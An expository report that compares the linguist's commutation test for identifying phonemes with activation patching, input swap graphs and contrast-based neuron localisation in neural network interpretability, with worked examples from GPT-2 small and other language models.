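# Identifying units in neural network representations by functional contrast

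## What does it mean to identify a unit by contrast?

Structural linguistics is a family of theories, mostly from the first half of the twentieth century, that treat a language as a system whose elements are defined by their relations to one another. In its best-known test, a linguist replaces one sound in a word with another and checks whether the result is a different word. Replacing the /p/ in English "pin" with /b/ gives "bin", so /p/ and /b/ are separate units of English.

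Neural networks, the trained systems behind speech recognition and chatbots, present a similar problem. A running network holds long lists of numbers, with nothing to mark where one meaningful element ends and the next begins. Activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another, looks much like the linguist's exchange of one sound for another. How similar they are depends on what the exchange establishes in linguistics, which is less than the example of "pin" and "bin" suggests.

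### Value

The reasoning goes back to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose *Course in General Linguistics* (1916; translated by Wade Baskin, 1959) was compiled from his lectures after his death. Saussure observed that the stream of sound has no natural divisions, and he held that thought has none either. He described a language as dividing both at once, as scissors cut the front and back of a sheet of paper together. A linguist therefore has to start with the whole language and analyze it to find its elements, because there is no stock of finished sounds to build it from.

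Saussure used the term "value" for what an element amounts to within the whole, and he explained it with money. To know what a five-franc piece is worth, one must know that it can buy a certain amount of bread, a different kind of thing, and how it compares with a one-franc piece, a thing of the same kind. Likewise, French "mouton" can mean what English "sheep" means, but the two words differ in value because English uses "mutton" for the meat on the table, so "sheep" covers less. Removing a word from a language also changes its neighbours. Saussure argued that if French had no "redouter" (dread), its content would pass to "craindre" (fear) and "avoir peur" (be afraid).

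He extended the argument to sounds. Most French speakers pronounce r at the back of the mouth and others trill it with the tip of the tongue, but the word stays the same. A speaker could even use the ch of German "Bach" for it. German speakers can't swap the two sounds this way, because their language has both an r and a ch and they must keep them apart. Russian speakers can add a puff of breath to their t without changing the word, but they can't freely palatalise it (raise the tongue towards the palate while saying it), because that difference separates the word for "speak" from the word for "he speaks". On this view, phonemes, the sound units of a language, are "opposing, relative, and negative entities": a French r only has to differ from the other sounds of French. Similarly, any small object can replace a lost chess knight and count as the knight, as long as the players move it as one.

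The book's most famous sentence is that "in language there are only differences without positive terms". Saussure immediately added that this holds only when sound and meaning are considered separately, and that the sign, which pairs a sound pattern with a concept, is something positive. The qualification matters because differences of sound count only where they correspond to differences of meaning, so anyone who wants to find the sound units needs access to both sound and meaning.

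### One phoneme or two?

Nikolai Trubetzkoy, a Russian linguist of the Prague school, turned this into a working discipline. He separated phonology, the study of what sounds do in a language, from phonetics, the study of sounds as physical events. That the contrast between voiced and voiceless consonants tells Russian words apart is a fact of phonology, as Trubetzkoy put it in *Principles of Phonology*, although "voiced" is itself a phonetic term. For deciding whether two sounds are one phoneme or two, he laid down four rules:

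1. If two sounds can occur in the same surroundings, and exchanging them never changes the meaning of a word, they are optional variants of one phoneme.
2. If two sounds can occur in the same surroundings, and exchanging them changes the word or makes it unrecognisable, they belong to two phonemes.
3. If two related sounds (alike in how speakers make them or in how they strike the ear) never occur in the same surroundings, they are variants of one phoneme, and the surroundings determine which variant appears.
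4. Two sounds that satisfy the third rule still belong to different phonemes if they can stand next to each other in a sequence.

A phoneme is a class of sounds that count as one unit in a given language because exchanging them never changes a word. Linguists now call these variants allophones. Two words that differ in one element and in meaning, like "pin" and "bin", are a minimal pair.

English p is the usual illustration. The p of "pin", written [pʰ], is aspirated, which means that a puff of breath follows it. The p of "spin", written [p], has no such puff. The b of "bin", written [b], is voiced, which means that the vocal folds vibrate or start vibrating almost at once. Replacing [pʰ] with [b] in "pin" gives a different word, "bin", so the second rule assigns the two sounds to different phonemes. Putting the plain [p] at the start of the word gives no third word. Dresher reports in *The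 Phoneme*, a survey of the concept's history, that the result is an oddly pronounced "pin" or an oddly pronounced "bin". English therefore has two phonemes for these three sounds. The first rule applies at the end of a word, where a speaker can finish "tap" with a puff or with closed lips without changing the word.

The exchange that turned "pin" into "bin" shows that English has a contrast at this place, but it changed both voicing and aspiration, since [pʰ] is voiceless and aspirated and [b] is neither. It therefore doesn't establish the textbook summary that voicing changes an English word and aspiration does not. That summary makes voicing the distinctive feature, the property that separates the two phonemes.

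The plain [p] in "spin" is hard to assign to a phoneme. It never occurs where [pʰ] does, so the third rule would make the two sounds variants of one phoneme. But it also never occurs where the initial sounds of "tin" and "kin" do, and analysts rule those out as partners only by appeal to phonetic similarity. Nor does it occur where [b] does, and similarity doesn't clearly settle whether it belongs with [pʰ] or [b]. English spells the sound with a p, and linguists who take voicing as the decisive property also group it with p. If aspiration is the decisive property, as some phonologists hold, Dresher notes that the sound fits better with b. The exchange test therefore gives the correct number of English phonemes but doesn't settle which one this sound belongs to.

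Other languages group the same sounds differently. In Hindi, "pal", with a plain p, means "moment", and "phal", with an aspirated p, means "fruit". Thai has three words that differ only in the first consonant: "pàa" (forest), "phàa" (to split) and "bàa" (shoulder). These three sounds are separate units in Thai, whereas English groups them into two. A recording of one isolated [p] would not show how its language groups these sounds, because the number of units is a property of the whole sound system.

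A single phoneme can cover a wide range of sounds. Pitta-Pitta, an Australian language that Dresher uses as an example, has at least eight distinguishable vowel sounds but only three vowel phonemes. Stress, neighbouring consonants and the shape of the syllable account for the other differences between the vowel sounds. A speaker has only three choices for the vowel between an initial m and a double r: "marra" (open), "mirri" (little girl) and "murra" (stick).

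One sound can belong to two phonemes. In Chukchee, a language of north-eastern Siberia, the phoneme i is pronounced [e] in words that contain one of certain low vowels, and the phoneme e is pronounced [e] in words that don't. If the test is applied strictly, [i] and [e] are different units, because swapping them in a word without low vowels can produce another word. Dresher observes that even the stricter phonologists of the 1940s accepted this overlap, because the rest of the word always shows which phoneme an [e] belongs to. In a neural network too, the same physical value may be one unit in one context and a different unit in another.

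### Two planes

The name "commutation test" comes from Louis Hjelmslev, the leading figure of the Copenhagen school, though historians have found the practice in a twelfth-century Icelandic treatise. *Glossematics and Contemporary Linguistic Theory*, his handout for lectures in Texas in 1961, defines the test using two planes of language. The expression plane holds sounds or letters, and the content plane holds what they convey. Two elements that can fill the same place in either plane have commutation, and are separate units, if replacing one with the other can entail a replacement in the opposite plane. Otherwise they are variants of one unit.

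Exchanging s and z is a commutation in English but makes no difference in Danish. The test also works from content to expression. Changing the content from "he" to "she" requires a different word in English, but not in Finnish, Hungarian or spoken Chinese, which use the same pronoun for both. "He" and "she" are therefore two units of content in English and one in Finnish, even though Finnish speakers distinguish between men and women.

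Hjelmslev used "substitution" only for exchanges that make no difference, and called those that do "commutation." In this report, a substitution test is any exchange of one element for another with the rest held fixed, whether or not it makes a difference.

Because of the word "can" in the definition, one minimal pair is enough to establish that two sounds are different units. But the claim that they are a single unit covers every word of the language, so no number of exchanges that fail to produce a different word quite proves it. Commutation can also fail in particular positions. English s and z distinguish words, but the plural ending after the t of "cats" is always s, so the two don't contrast there. Hjelmslev called this a suspended commutation. A result obtained in one position therefore may not hold in others.

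He also differed from most phonologists by starting with the largest chains, a whole text if need be, rather than with minimal elements such as phonemes. He then divided these chains step by step, turning Saussure's order of work, from the whole to the parts, into a procedure.

### What could stand here, and what stands beside it

The exchange test relies on a distinction between syntagmatic and paradigmatic relations. Syntagmatic relations hold between elements that are present together in a chain, such as the p, the vowel and the n in "pin". Paradigmatic relations hold between an element and the absent alternatives that could have taken its place. The p in "pin" has this relation to b, t, f and w, which would have made "bin", "tin", "fin" and "win". Hjelmslev described syntagmatic relations as "both-and" and paradigmatic relations as "either-or".

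Saussure made the same distinction, but his second category, associative relations, was broader and included anything that a word brings to mind. French "enseignement" (teaching) recalls "enseigner" (to teach) because of the shared stem, "armement" because of the shared ending and "éducation" because of the meaning. Later linguists narrowed this category to the paradigm, the set of elements that can fill one slot. An exchange test requires the narrower notion because it holds the syntagmatic context fixed and replaces one element with another from the same paradigm.

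Each kind of relation provides evidence that the other lacks. An observer who saw only chains of sounds could learn that [p] follows s and [pʰ] does not, but not that the difference never distinguishes one word from another. A list of alternatives alone would not show that [p] and [pʰ] occur in different positions.

### Layers, activations, neurons, directions

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeated small corrections, and afterwards they usually stay fixed. The calculation is divided into layers, each of which computes new numbers from those that earlier layers produced. A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The layers revise these lists, mixing in information from other tokens, until the last layer gives a score to every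 token that might come next. Many speech models work similarly on slices of a recording, each lasting a few hundredths of a second.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes at a given place while processing a given input. They depend on the input as well as the weights, so "pin" and "bin" produce different activations even though they pass through the same weights. A neuron here is one entry in a layer's list of activations, so a layer with four thousand neurons produces four thousand numbers for each token.

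It helps to think of a list of numbers geometrically. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and four thousand fix a point in a space that nobody can picture but in which the same arithmetic works. A direction is a line in that space, usually one that runs at an angle to the axes and so involves many neurons at once. To find how far an activation extends along a direction, multiply each neuron's value by that neuron's share in the direction and add up the results:

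amount along the direction = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations and d₁ to dₙ are the shares, scaled so that their squares add to 1. If two neurons have activations 3 and 4, and the direction has shares 0.6 and 0.8, the amount is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A single neuron is a direction with one share of 1 and all others 0. Several directions together span a subspace, as two crossing lines span a plane.

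A representation is the whole pattern of activations in which a network carries information about its input. A unit is any part of that pattern, such as a neuron, a direction or a subspace, that someone proposes as one element of the system. Units have to be proposed because the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one way of dividing the activation space over another.

### Two claims

The linguistic tradition conflates two claims. The first is that we can identify units by exchanging elements on one side, such as sound, and checking for a difference on the other, such as meaning. The second is that units consist only of their relations to one another. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. Chemists, for example, identify acids by their effect on litmus paper without thinking that an acid consists of that effect.

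Trubetzkoy's practice fits the claim about method better than the claim about nature. His third rule requires that two sounds be related before they can count as variants. Without that requirement, the p of "spin" could just as well be a variant of t or k. The rule uses the physical sound where relations alone do not decide. Scheer (2026), in *Phonetics in phonology*, sums up Saussure's position as "no phonetics in phonology", and in his subtitle he describes Jakobson, Trubetzkoy and Martinet as living "in sin" against it.

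Still, there is good evidence that relations play a strong role. The American linguist Edward Sapir invented two languages whose consonants mostly differ but form exactly the same pattern, so that each consonant in one has a counterpart in the same position in the other. Roman Jakobson, Trubetzkoy's colleague in Prague, compared the short vowels of Czech and Slovak, which are almost the same except that Slovak has an extra front vowel like the one in English "cat". In his analysis, this addition changes the make-up of all the other vowels. Slovak a counts as a back vowel because it contrasts with the extra front vowel, while the nearly identical Czech a has no such contrast and counts as neither front nor back. Trubetzkoy similarly argued that German r varies freely from speaker to speaker because it has little to contrast with, while Czech r is always a clear trill because it must stay distinct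 from sounds close to it.

These cases, all described by Dresher, show that the system determines much of what a phoneme is, but not that it determines everything. Sapir's two patterns match partly because he arranged them by phonetic kind, and Dresher adds that describing the match exactly seems to require some notion of distinctive features. Philosophers still dispute whether a unit could have no content besides its relations.

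If the claim about nature is true, it also limits the method. When each element depends on all the others, as the Slovak vowels do, exchanging one "with the rest held fixed" works only if the exchange leaves the system unchanged. Replacing p with b in a word meets this condition because English has both sounds before and after, whereas deleting b from English would change the system.

### What changes in a network

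An experimenter can't ask a network whether "pin" and "bin" mean different things, so the network's output has to serve as an imperfect substitute for meaning. A speaker's judgement that two words differ is close to yes or no, whereas a model's output is a set of scores that almost any interference shifts a little. The experimenter must decide which scores to compare and how large a shift counts. Outputs also respond to things that have no bearing on meaning. For example, a part of the network that controls capital letters would pass a test that required only some change in the output. Much therefore depends on choosing a specific contrast, as linguists did when they asked whether one particular word had turned into another.

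The other, more serious change is that nobody supplies the segments to exchange. In practice, a linguist starts with an alphabet, a trained ear and a few dozen plausible candidates, even though Saussure and Hjelmslev insisted that language does not come already divided. In a layer with four thousand neurons, the candidates include every neuron and an unlimited number of directions. Exchange can be used to test a candidate but not to generate one, so finding candidates requires separate methods.

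A unit may also not have a single place in the network. Phonologists never agreed on whether a phoneme has a single stored form. According to Dresher, Stephen Anderson thinks Saussure's view is closest to a theory in which every variant keeps its full phonetic detail. In that theory, a system of rules, rather than any one representation, makes the variants count as the same. A speech model that worked this way could distinguish "pin" from "bin" perfectly without having a single direction that represents p.

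Substitutions are easier to control in a network than in recorded speech. A sound editor who replaces the p in a recording of "pin" with a b also disturbs the start of the vowel, which carries traces of the consonant before it. In a network, the experimenter can repeat a run exactly and replace chosen numbers while leaving every other number at that point unchanged. But the new combination may be one that no real input would produce. A listener can report that an unaspirated "pin" sounds odd, whereas the later layers of a network process the unnatural combination as usual and produce scores that look like any others.

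## How is a substitution test run inside a network?

In activation patching, an experimenter runs a network on two inputs, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish. If the output moves towards the answer for the first input, that activation carried some of the difference between the two inputs.

Researchers developed the technique between 2020 and 2023, using language models that are tiny by current standards. Their papers still supply the clearest worked examples. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied which neurons and attention heads pass gender bias from a model's input to its output. (An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information from one token's position to another's.) They found the effects concentrated in a small part of the network.

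### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An experiment to find where the model handles the landmark goes like this:

1. Choose a contrast. Here it is the landmark, and the competing answers are "Rome" and "Paris".
2. Write two inputs that differ only in that respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". They should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.
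3. Run the model on the first input and save its activations. This is the source run.
4. Start a run on the second input, the base run, and overwrite one activation with its saved value.
5. Let the later layers compute from the altered state as usual.
6. Measure how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".

The experimenter then repeats the last three steps for other places in the network. A patch can cover a layer's entire output at one token, or as little as one neuron.

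For the measurement, experimenters mostly use the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, known as logits. The logit difference here is the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". To compare results between pairs of inputs, they put it on a common scale. By convention the input with the behaviour of interest is "clean" and the contrasting input is "corrupted", though nothing need be wrong with it. The normalised effect of a patch is then:

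(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.6 in the patched run. The normalised effect is (2.6 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.9, so the patch restored 90% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A value of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference. The value is below 0 if the patch pushes the model further towards the wrong answer, and above 1 if it raises the logit difference beyond its clean value.

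Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) applied the same steps to sound in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They retrained an image classifier to recognise everyday noises from spectrograms, which show how a sound's energy is spread over time and pitch. They then copied activations from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner into a run on a recording of rain. Replacing the output of one module in the network's first block raised the vacuum-cleaner logit from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the answer from rain to vacuum cleaner. Patching the corresponding module in the second or third block alone also changed the answer, so any one of the three was enough for this pair of recordings. These results don't show whether the network needs any of them.

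### Two directions

Patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the right answer, while patching a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the clean value was necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and warn that the two are not symmetric. For noising, the natural measure is the share of the logit difference that the patch removes, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted).

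Suppose that units A and B both carry the information that the landmark is in Rome, and that the rest of the network needs only one of them (an OR relation). Restoring A in a corrupted run brings back the right answer, so denoising measures a full effect for A. Corrupting A in a clean run changes nothing, because B still has the right value, so noising measures no effect for A.

Now suppose the network needs both units, so they are joined by AND. Restoring A alone does not recover the answer, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone destroys the answer.

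| | Clean A into corrupted run | Corrupted A into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| State of the two units | A right, B wrong | A wrong, B right |
| Joined by OR | answer returns, effect 1 | answer stays, effect 0 |
| Joined by AND | answer stays wrong, effect 0 | answer is lost, effect 1 |

The table follows from simple arithmetic. If A and B together carry everything that distinguishes the two runs, then putting clean A into the corrupted run produces the same mixture as putting corrupted B into the clean run. The effect of restoring A and the effect of corrupting B must therefore add up to 1. An experimenter who reports both has made one measurement and compared it with two starting points.

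Real networks contain both patterns. An OR arises when a network has backup parts. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, that take over a job only when the usual heads are ablated (removed). An AND arises when one part depends on another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. With random words as the corrupted input, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because neither word restores the answer without the other. The neuron's clean value restores the answer by itself, because an activation copied from a clean run already contains the results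 of all the clean steps before it.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, accordingly recommends denoising for OR and noising for AND. Nobody knows in advance which arrangement a network has, so a null result is easy to misread. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, put corrupted values into clean runs and interpret an effect near zero as a sign that the component is not on a causal path to the output difference. An OR pair is a counterexample, because each unit would score zero even though either could produce the answer. Their own results may avoid this problem because they patch whole layers, which tends to replace redundant components together, but the rule isn't safe for single heads or neurons.

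### Choosing the contrast

A patch can only reveal parts of the network that handle the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the phrase "The Colosseum is in". If the second input is the same phrase in Italian, patching locates where the model represents the language. If it is "The Louvre is in", patching locates where the model represents the landmark. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates the part that selects which fact about the landmark to recall. Patching does not reveal what the two inputs share, so a pair about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden would reveal where a model distinguishes the two, but not where it represents that both are political leaders.

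The most heavily studied example is indirect object identification, in which the model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. The most relevant here are the Name Mover heads, which copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the end, and the S-Inhibition heads, which make the Name Movers less likely to copy the repeated name.

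Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much of this circuit an experimenter would find with different corrupted inputs. They patched one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average. Two reasonable contrasts for nominally the same task gave different results. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary" and measured the logit difference, they detected only one of the three Name Movers. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three. They explain that the first change traces the answer's identity or its position, whereas the second keeps the positions fixed and so shows where the model processes the names themselves.

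Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of corrupting the input: replacing a word with a similar one, and adding random noise to the numbers that represent the word. Adding noise means the experimenter doesn't have to write a second sentence. Experiments with noise produced the well-known result that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-to-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but hardly any peak when they replaced the landmark with another one.

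The Name Movers' attention may explain why. On ordinary sentences, they directed 58% of their attention to the right name, and replacing a word only swapped the two names' roles. With noise, their attention was spread over both names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference when a word had been replaced, but only about half of it when noise had been added. Zhang and Nanda call this tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism as well as removing the information.

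### Choosing the measure

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels anything that raises both equally, so a head that merely favours names over other words doesn't affect the difference. This addresses much of the worry that a change in output need not be a change in meaning. Logits also suit the way these models compute. Each part adds its contribution to a running total, the residual stream, from which the model calculates the logits. A part that adds 2 to a logit does so whatever the others have done, but the same addition can raise the probability of the answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

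Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide the effect of a patch that lowers it. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they measured probability, because the right name had an average probability of only 3% in the corrupted run, and no patch could lower that average by more than three percentage points. They detected the head when they measured the logit difference.

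The logit difference can also mislead. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Paris" a logit of 5 and "Rome" a logit of 1, a difference of −4, while the clean difference is +4. A patch that simply damages the network might lower the logit for "Paris" to 1 and leave "Rome" where it was. The difference is now 0 and the normalised effect is 0.5, although the logit for "Rome" has not risen. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. They also recommend against relying on the top answer alone in exploratory work, because many parts may each contribute a little, and a yes-or-no measure registers only the part that happens to push the answer over the threshold.

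### How close is this to commutation?

In both tests, the replacement is a value that could have occurred in the same place. A linguist takes it from the paradigm, such as the consonants that can begin "-in", and an experimenter takes it from the values that the activation has on comparable inputs. Some experimenters overwrite activations with zeros or averages instead, but *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that such values take the model too far from any state it could really be in.

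In both tests, a successful exchange is also stronger evidence than a failed one. In a network, an OR pair is another reason to distrust a failure.

Commutation and activation patching are used to answer different questions. In a commutation test, the linguist knows the slot, such as the start of a word, and asks whether two sounds that can fill it are one unit or two. In the usual activation patching experiment, the experimenter picks two inputs with different answers and looks for the slot that carries the difference.

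A patch is also a less complete exchange than a linguist's substitution. "Pin" and "bin" differ in one sound, so exchanging that sound turns one word completely into the other, whichever word the linguist starts from. Two runs of a network may start from inputs that differ in one token, but the layers soon spread that difference over thousands of numbers. A patch replaces only some of those numbers, which leaves a mixture that matches neither input. Denoising and noising can therefore give different results.

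Denoising and noising, the two directions of patching, both test the effect of the internal state on the output. They therefore don't correspond to the two directions in which Hjelmslev tested between his planes, from expression to content and from content to expression. The counterpart of his second test would be to change what an input means and see whether the activation changes.

The rest of the network is held fixed only at the layer where the experimenter makes the patch. Everything downstream changes in response, so a head may affect the answer directly or only through another head. To separate these two cases, Wang and colleagues devised path patching, which passes the replaced value to selected later parts and leaves the other heads as they were.

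### Exchanges that should change nothing

A claim about a network also needs support from invariance checks, which are exchanges that should make no difference, just as the optional puff of air at the end of "tap" doesn't change the word. If a head carries the position of a name, replacing its value with one from a sentence where the name is in a different position should change the output, but using a value from a sentence with a different name in the same position should not.

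Wang and colleagues ran both on the indirect-object circuit. The S-Inhibition heads use two signals to steer the Name Movers, one for the position of the repeated name and a weaker one for the name itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) paraphrases the stronger signal as an instruction not to attend to the first (or second) name. Wang and colleagues suspected that this position signal came from two groups of earlier heads. When they patched those heads with values from sentences that had a different position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads themselves. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, it fell by less than 8% as much.

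Together, the two results show that these heads carry the position but not the name, at least for this task. The first result alone would also have been consistent with heads that carry both. In phonological terms, the two positions are separate units for these heads, and the different names are free variants.

Wang and colleagues had to guess what the heads carried before they could design these sentences. Input swap graphs, a later technique, are meant to avoid this guess. The experimenter picks one component, such as an attention head, and about a hundred sentences. For each pair of sentences, the experimenter runs the model on the first but gives the component the value it would have had on the second. The experimenter then measures how much the output changes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. These measurements form a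 graph that links the sentences, with a strong link where the swap made little difference. A standard clustering algorithm finds groups of sentences whose values can be swapped with little effect, and the experimenter looks for a property that is constant within each group and varies between groups.

The slot is now fixed and the test sorts the fillers, so this is the linguist's question applied to a network. The test applies Trubetzkoy's first rule, on optional variants, to a hundred sentences at a time.

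For one of the Name Movers in GPT-2 small, the groups matched the name that the model should output, except for a few sentences that mentioned a bone. When the exchange changed only this head's query, and not the information it passed on, the sentences fell into two groups according to whether the repeated name came first or second. An S-Inhibition head gave the same two groups, with fainter subgroups for the repeated name, which agrees with the earlier finding that position matters more than the name itself. These results confirmed what was already known, but a minor head unexpectedly grouped sentences by the gender usually associated with the repeated name. Nobody had thought to test for gender, because the task doesn't require it.

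The groups also successfully predicted new results. The experiment gave the steering components values from sentences whose repeated name matched the right answer in position, identity and gender. This changed GPT-2 small's average logit difference from +3.8 to −2.9, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The same procedure weakened the preference for the right answer in three models of 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters and reversed it in two of them, but never as completely as in GPT-2 small.

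The method does not identify units, for several reasons. Two inputs can be exchangeable by coincidence. If a component stores a sum and the program outputs only whether the sum is odd or even, the component's values 3 and 5 are exchangeable although it stores them as different numbers. The difference may matter elsewhere in the system, which a hundred sentences about two people and a gift do not fully cover. If it never mattered, a strict structuralist would say that the system contained no such difference. Exchangeability can also hold in only one direction. If a program multiplies two numbers and the first is 0, the second can take any value without effect, much as English s and z stop contrasting after the t of "cats".

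The Name Mover's clear groups blurred when the experiment used the logit difference as its measure, because different names can happen to give the same single number. A person still has to choose the component at the start and interpret the groups at the end. In the larger models, many components matched none of the eight properties the experimenter had thought of. A head that carries two things at once gives overlapping groups, which suggests that a whole head may be the wrong size for a unit.

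### Practice in 2026

Recent work still uses matched pairs and the contrast between logits, but takes more care with both. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, studied what language models do when a comment or a function name contradicts the code. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs. In the first version everything agrees, in the second a word changes, such as "even" to "odd", and in the third the code itself changes, for example from 0 to 1. They kept the number of tokens the same for each change in all four models, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they patched in both directions.

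Their score is a normalised effect like the one above. If the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ, the formula divides by a number close to zero. If the logit differences were 0.05 and 0.01, for example, a patch that shifted the output by only 0.04 would score a perfect 1. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore checked their results again without the pairs whose clean and corrupted logit differences were less than 0.1 apart. They also ignored places with an effect below 0.3, and repeated the analysis with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. The pattern stayed similar.

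The median best effect was 1.01 at the changed word, around layer 2, and 1.00 at the last token, around layers 23 to 26. These numbers are not very informative, because replacing the model's entire state at the changed word in an early layer is nearly the same as typing the other word, and the model computes its answer from the last token's final state. The more interesting result is that around layers 10 and 11, a few other tokens carried part of the difference, with a median effect of 0.52. Half of the runs had no more than one such token. If the contrast between "even" and "odd" is a unit in these models, it moves from token to token during the calculation.

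Testing every place separately is slow, so some experimenters use an approximation called attribution patching. Cirillo and colleagues describe it as a straight-line estimate, made by multiplying the change in each activation by the rate at which the output measure responds to small changes in it, then adding up the results. If the logit difference rises by 0.5 for each unit of a neuron's activation, and the source value is 4 units higher, the estimated effect is 2. Two ordinary runs and one backward calculation cover the whole network, but the estimate can be wrong wherever the response isn't a straight line. Nanda's post *Attribution Patching* still starts from two prompts that differ in one key detail, so experimenters need to choose the contrast as carefully as they would for the slower method.

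Such a pair is hardest to write when the details depend on one another. Anderson and colleagues, who look for the layers through which a person's group membership influences a prediction, made their pairs in two ways. They either flipped the entry for group membership in a table of data and left the rest of the record alone, or had a language model rewrite the record, changing whatever else it predicted would have been different. Flipping one entry gives a true minimal pair, but the new record may describe an implausible person. The rewritten record is meant to be more plausible, but when it differs in several entries, a successful patch no longer shows which of those differences the activation encoded.

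## Can units be found by comparing activity and then removing them?

An experimenter using activation patching has to choose what to patch, and a model may have over a hundred thousand neurons. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with the brain, and they narrow the search with a method called functional localisation. To find the regions that process language, they scan people reading sentences and then lists of made-up words. Both tasks involve looking at letters, so the visual areas respond about equally to each. Neuroscientists call the regions that respond more to sentences the language network.

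AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this method to language models, using the same materials as the brain scans. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded the activation of every neuron at the output of every layer. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 neurons has 131,072 candidates. They ranked the neurons by how much more strongly they responded to sentences, set the activations of the top 1% or fewer to zero, and tested the model's grammar. They then repeated the test with an equal number of neurons, picked at random from the rest, set to zero instead.

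The ranking uses Welch's t-statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the neuron's average response strengths in the two conditions, s₁ and s₂ are the spreads of its responses, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of inputs. If a neuron averages 2.0 on the sentences and 1.7 on the non-words, with a spread of 0.5 in both, its t is about 6.6. With a spread of 5, t would be about 0.7. A neuron with a small but consistent difference can therefore rank above one with a larger but more variable difference.

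Removing the selected neurons greatly reduced some models' accuracy on grammar tests. One of these tests, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Gemma-2B chose correctly in 81% of pairs. Removing 46 selected neurons reduced this to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while removing 46 random neurons left it at 81%. Llama 3.1 8B was more robust. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 67% only after it lost 1,310 selected neurons, and removing random neurons again made almost no difference.

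The results were less consistent for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning neurons by contrasting hard sums with easy ones, and for neurons involved in understanding other people's beliefs by contrasting stories about mistaken beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found specialised neurons for reasoning in three of ten models and for beliefs in four. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the supposed reasoning neurons lowered the score on mathematics questions from 49% to 40%, but removing random neurons lowered it to 39%. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds a second comparison for these two abilities, with the neurons least active during the task.

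### How this differs from exchange

A difference in activity is only a correlation. Sentences differ from strings of non-words in grammar, meaning and how familiar the words are, and a neuron that responded to any of these could be selected. AlKhamissi and colleagues reduced this worry by testing the selected neurons on scrambled words, nonsense with normal grammar, arithmetic and computer code. The neurons still responded most to real sentences. But these tests do not show what later layers do with the response.

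The ranking can also miss good candidates, because it ignores whether an activation is positive or negative. A neuron with a value of +2 for every singular subject and −2 for every plural one would separate the two perfectly. But its response strength would be 2 in both cases, so its t would be zero.

Removal and exchange provide different kinds of causal evidence. Leaving the p out of "pin" gives "in", which shows that the p contributed something to the word. It doesn't show that p and b are different units, because the test doesn't involve b. Similarly, removing a neuron can show that the model needed it without showing which alternatives it distinguishes. Removing a neuron that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural would impair the model's performance, but so might removing one that only keeps activations in later layers within their usual range.

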